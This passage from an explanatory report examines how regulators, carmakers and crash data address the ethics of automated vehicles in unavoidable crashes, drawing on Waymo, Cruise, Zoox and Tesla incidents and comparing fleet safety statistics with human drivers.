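| EU, Regulation 2022/1426 | No weighting by personal characteristics; people outside may not rank below people inside | Numbers, and how to combine different risks |
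| UN, Regulation 157 | No foreseeable and preventable collisions; avoid a collision if this won't cause another | Crashes in which every manoeuvre causes a collision |
| UK, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers | Any ranking of victims |
| US, federal crash-reporting order | Companies must report crashes | The choice of principle |
| Shenzhen, 2022 regulation | The driver pays for a crash that is the car's fault, or the owner or manager if the car has no driver | The choice of principle |

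The EU regulation, which sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, comes closest to prescribing a principle. Its rules for emergencies forbid prioritizing the lives of people inside the vehicle over the lives of people outside it. This rules out the strict self-protective car, which the German act does not clearly forbid. The regulation does not forbid the reverse, so a maker could still sell a car that puts pedestrians ahead of its occupants.

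Setting the ethical knob to give the occupant a weight above 0.5 would seem to break this rule. But in the tunnel, such a car acts like an impartial one until the weight reaches about 0.68, so an approval authority that tested only a few crashes could miss a preference that would matter in others. The rule also doesn't apply to a car that always brakes in its lane, though braking often favours the occupants.

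An expert group that included Bonnefon took a different approach in its 2020 report to the European Commission on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. The group thought regulators may be unable to specify exactly how a car should behave in an unavoidable crash. It said the behaviour could still be ethical if it followed from how the car distributes risk all the time, provided that this distribution improved safety and reduced inequality between groups of road users. The recommendation is not binding, but the Munich planner works in a similar way.

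UN Regulation 157 applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and hand control back to a driver when necessary. Such a car must avoid a collision if it can do so safely and without causing another. The tunnel falls outside this rule because all three manoeuvres end in a collision. The original version also barred the car from crossing lane markings during an emergency manoeuvre, which made braking in lane close to compulsory, although nobody presented this as an ethical principle. Later amendments allowed automated lane changes, and UN negotiators have since worked on a broader regulation for driverless cars.

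Regulators can use the British standard of a "careful and competent" human driver to judge how a car drove in the minutes and seconds before a crash. The Waymo that hit the girl in Santa Monica, for example, was within the 25 mph limit. But according to the NTSB, the collision happened about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, and a careful driver might have gone slower there. The standard gives much less help once a crash is certain, because courts rarely have to decide which way a careful driver should have swerved.

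The UK act leaves the detail to a statement of safety principles that ministers must write. The statement could include a rule about victims, but the act requires only that it be designed to make self-driving cars as safe as careful drivers and roads safer overall. The government has aimed to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

In 2016 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) came close to asking makers for their principles. The ethics section of its voluntary guidance asked companies to be open about how they developed their rules for resolving ethical conflicts, and to seek input from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users. The agency left that section out of its 2017 guidance. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes, but it does not require them to report how far their cars drive, as the Insurance Institute for Highway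 Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, points out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

### What makers have said

Only Mercedes has announced a policy of putting occupants first, and the policy did not last. At the Paris motor show in October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety for the company, told *Car and Driver* that a car should save the person you know you can save. He said that if sacrificing the car spared other people, nobody could be sure what would happen to them next. He also said that nearly all of the engineering effort should go into preventing such situations.

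After an interview with a Mercedes manager, newspapers reported that a self-driving Mercedes would run over a child to protect its passengers. Daimler, which then owned the brand, responded that the interview had misrepresented him and that it had made no decision in favour of occupants. It added that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives, and that German law would not permit choosing one person over another.

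The retraction shows that a carmaker could not defend self-protection in public, at least in 2016. It shows less about the cars themselves, because Daimler did not publish a rule to replace the one it disowned.

Google's engineers gave a different answer around the same time. Chris Urmson, who led the company's self-driving project (now Waymo) until 2016, said its cars would try hardest to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then moving vehicles, and then stationary objects. His colleague Andrew Chatham told the *Guardian* in 2016 that the team had yet to meet a real dilemma and that the answer was almost always to "slam on the brakes". In a few crashes, a car following Urmson's ranking would have steered differently from one following von Hugo's, so a mixed fleet is not purely hypothetical. But both rankings came from remarks by individuals about software that has since changed a great deal.

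Companies are more guarded in formal documents. In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (2021), Martinho, Herber and colleagues at Delft University of Technology compared the academic literature with reports by companies that had permits to test self-driving cars in California. They found that the companies wrote a good deal about safety and cybersecurity and accepted that some crashes would still happen. The reports did not directly address dilemmas like the trolley problem, although some passages hinted at concern about them. The companies differed over how much authority to give remote operators, and they seemed to favour designs that would keep their legal liability low.

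That last finding suggests that makers might build cars that behave alike without agreeing on ethics. If lawyers in every company prefer a car that obeys the traffic code and brakes, most cars will do that. Cars could still behave differently where their makers face different liability rules, and a company may have a private policy that it has no legal reason to publish.

In 2026 a former Waymo employee claimed that self-driving cars will never have to choose between victims. Experience so far supports only the claim that such choices are very rare, because a case like Goodall's bridge could still happen.

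Deployed cars also have to rank dangers in less dramatic situations. In a recall filing that NHTSA published in 2026, Waymo said that on 18 May seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area where construction was under way. Waymo attributed this to its software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognise the construction zone, or to both. In April, other Waymo cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and the company had restricted freeway driving as a result.

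If the software did rank the other hazards too high, it gave too little weight to entering a lane where people might be working. That could move risk from people in traffic to road workers, even though it doesn't look like a trolley problem. The filing doesn't show that Waymo intended this, and the cars may instead have failed to recognise the work zone, which would involve no ranking of hazards. Still, the case shows how a company could sincerely say that its cars never choose between people, yet leave out how their software might shift risk from one group to another.

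Stopping can also be the wrong choice. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. After hitting her, the car tried to pull over with her underneath. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that it dragged her and probably injured her further. In Scottsdale, Arizona, two years later, a Waymo stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out, and it stayed there, according to an incident report quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The first car should have stayed still and the second should have moved, but each had to detect where the person was to choose correctly. A principle about whom to protect could not have made up for missing that information.

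### Three companies on one street in Austin

By autumn 2026, passengers in Austin, Texas, could ride in driverless taxis from three companies. Tesla put dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, on the city's streets on 3 September (Gay, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab*, Associated Press). Waymo and Amazon's Zoox were already there.

In October, a passer-by filmed a Waymo, a Zoox and a Cybercab taxi blocking one another on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The fullest description is in a Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026). The Waymo and the Zoox met head-on, and the Cybercab got caught up with them. According to the person filming, the Waymo kept edging forward. The Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way, but after several attempts the three were still stuck.

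According to the same item, cars from different companies cannot communicate or negotiate who goes first, so each must rely on its own sensors and software. Human drivers would probably have settled it with a wave. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, adds a plausible reason, which is that developers trained these cars to cope with people, and other companies' robotaxis behave oddly in ways that people don't.

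Both accounts rest on the video, and neither includes an explanation from Waymo, Zoox or Tesla. We therefore don't know whether the Waymo's software treated the car as having priority, detected no room to reverse or simply waited for a gap. We also don't know whether staff eventually intervened.

A second standoff followed within days. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reports that a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Cybercab as another Waymo came up behind. The Cybercab's passenger, Chase Dowling, posted photographs. Waymo operated two of the three cars, so sharing an operator, and presumably software, was not enough to keep the street clear. The first Waymo might have helped by messaging the second to hang back and leave the Cybercab room to reverse.

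These incidents are good evidence that separately designed cars already fail to coordinate, as in the game with four pedestrians. They aren't evidence that the cars follow different crash ethics, because nobody was about to be hurt, and a car's refusal to reverse on a side street doesn't show whether it would sacrifice its occupant in a crash. The standoffs do suggest that coordination will need deliberate work even when every car has plenty of time.

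Such meetings will become more common if the fleets keep growing. According to the Chinese item, Waymo's Austin fleet has about 250 cars. Alvarez reports that Tesla had more than 1,000 vehicles registered to its robotaxi service in Texas by late October.

### The crash in Phoenix

At about 11:15 a.m. on 16 November 2026, an SUV hit one of two Waymo robotaxis stopped at the junction of 20th Street and Van Buren Street in Phoenix. ABC15's *Three hospitalized after SUV seen colliding with multiple Waymo vehicles in Phoenix* (2026) is one of several local reports of the crash. According to Waymo's account, as summarised by The Machine Record, the impact pushed that car into the next lane, where it struck the other Waymo. It also struck the vehicle behind it.

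Wong (2026) reports in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* that one person had life-threatening injuries and two had less serious ones. The Machine Record, citing another local station, says the critically injured person was the SUV's driver and one of the others had been in a Waymo. Police thought speed might have been a factor but had no estimate of how fast the SUV was going.

The first Waymo was in much the same position as Goodall's hemmed-in car at a signal. If it had detected the SUV two seconds before impact and had clear space ahead, it could have accelerated at 3 m/s² and moved 6 metres, a little more than its own length. With one second of warning, it could have moved only 1.5 metres. It would also have had to enter the junction, where it might have endangered someone else. It isn't clear from the local reports how much warning the car had, or whether it had any space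 to use.

The crash shows that a self-driving car can hit someone else without its software having made any decision, and that people who ride in driverless cars still depend on how others drive. It gives no information about whom a Waymo would protect, and it wasn't a failure of coordination between companies, since both self-driving cars belonged to Waymo. Something similar happened in Tempe, near Phoenix, that January. FOX 10 Phoenix's *2 Waymos involved in multi-vehicle collision in Tempe, suspected DUI driver arrested* reports that a driver ran a red light and hit another car, injuring the three people in it, and that this crash led to two Waymos being struck.

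### How safe are the fleets?

Waymo publishes the most data of any operator. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with estimates for human drivers on similar streets in the same cities, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
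|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in the Waymo, or in the human driver's own vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Someone suffered a serious injury or died | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

People outside the cars benefit as well as passengers. Human drivers would have had about 93 crashes that injured pedestrians over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had 7. For cyclists the figures are 65 and 9, and for motorcyclists 43 and 8. Waymo's cars have not made passengers safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk, though these figures don't show what the cars would do in an unavoidable crash.

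When a human driver has a crash in which an airbag deploys, her own vehicle's airbag deploys about two thirds of the time. For Waymo the proportion is about one sixth, so most of these crashes set off airbags only in somebody else's vehicle. The kinds of crash Waymo has offer a simpler explanation for this difference than self-protection does. Waymo has almost eliminated some types, such as collisions at junctions, but has reduced rear-end crashes much less. A car that runs into the back of a Waymo is more likely to set off its own front airbags than the Waymo's.

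The independent study supports Waymo's main claim but finds a smaller improvement. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS read descriptions of crashes that companies reported to the government between 2021 and 2024. They kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, ignoring the cost of replacing expensive sensors. This left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Smart Cities Dive reports a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Crashes that injured someone were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

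Results varied widely between cities. The IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it found 4% more, but from a small sample. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but its figure measures something different from the IIHS's. It covers crashes with injuries and runs to mid-2026. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to reflect the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS compared the cars with human drivers across the whole urban area.

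Judging whether someone would have called the police is subjective, and Teoh and colleagues say the method can't continue as the number of crashes grows. Their study also isn't fully independent, because the mileage data came from Waymo. Still, the two analyses handle unreported human crashes differently and both find that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, so that finding is fairly secure for the cities and streets they cover. Both analyses leave out freeways, where higher speeds make stopping harder.

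Total crashes can rise even as the crash rate falls. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. The Star reports in *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) that by August the company had expanded to 15 US cities, where its cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for.

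Outsiders cannot calculate a comparable rate for other companies. The IIHS study counted 10 Zoox crashes serious enough to report to the police, but Zoox did not publish the miles its cars had driven, so the count does not show whether its record is good or bad. Of the three companies in the Austin standoff, only Waymo has a crash rate that outsiders have been able to check. A city could not tell from these figures whether one company's cars put pedestrians at more risk than another's.

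Even with complete mileage data, researchers would learn little about crash ethics for a long time. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles, or one in every 90 million. If the ethics setting mattered in one in a hundred of those crashes, it would matter once in 9 billion miles, about 33 times the distance the fleet had driven by June. Long-term crash trends could in principle expose a hidden preference, as Goodall hopes, but with cars this safe, the trend could take decades to appear.

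In its comparison with human drivers, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, because police data on human drivers leave out vehicles that nothing touched. That makes the comparison fairer, but it would exclude some of the harm that worries Berkey, such as a crash that Berkey's self-protective SUV causes without being touched. Companies may still have to report such a crash to NHTSA if someone alleges that their car contributed to it, so those reports are a better place to start looking for differences in crash ethics than the published rates.
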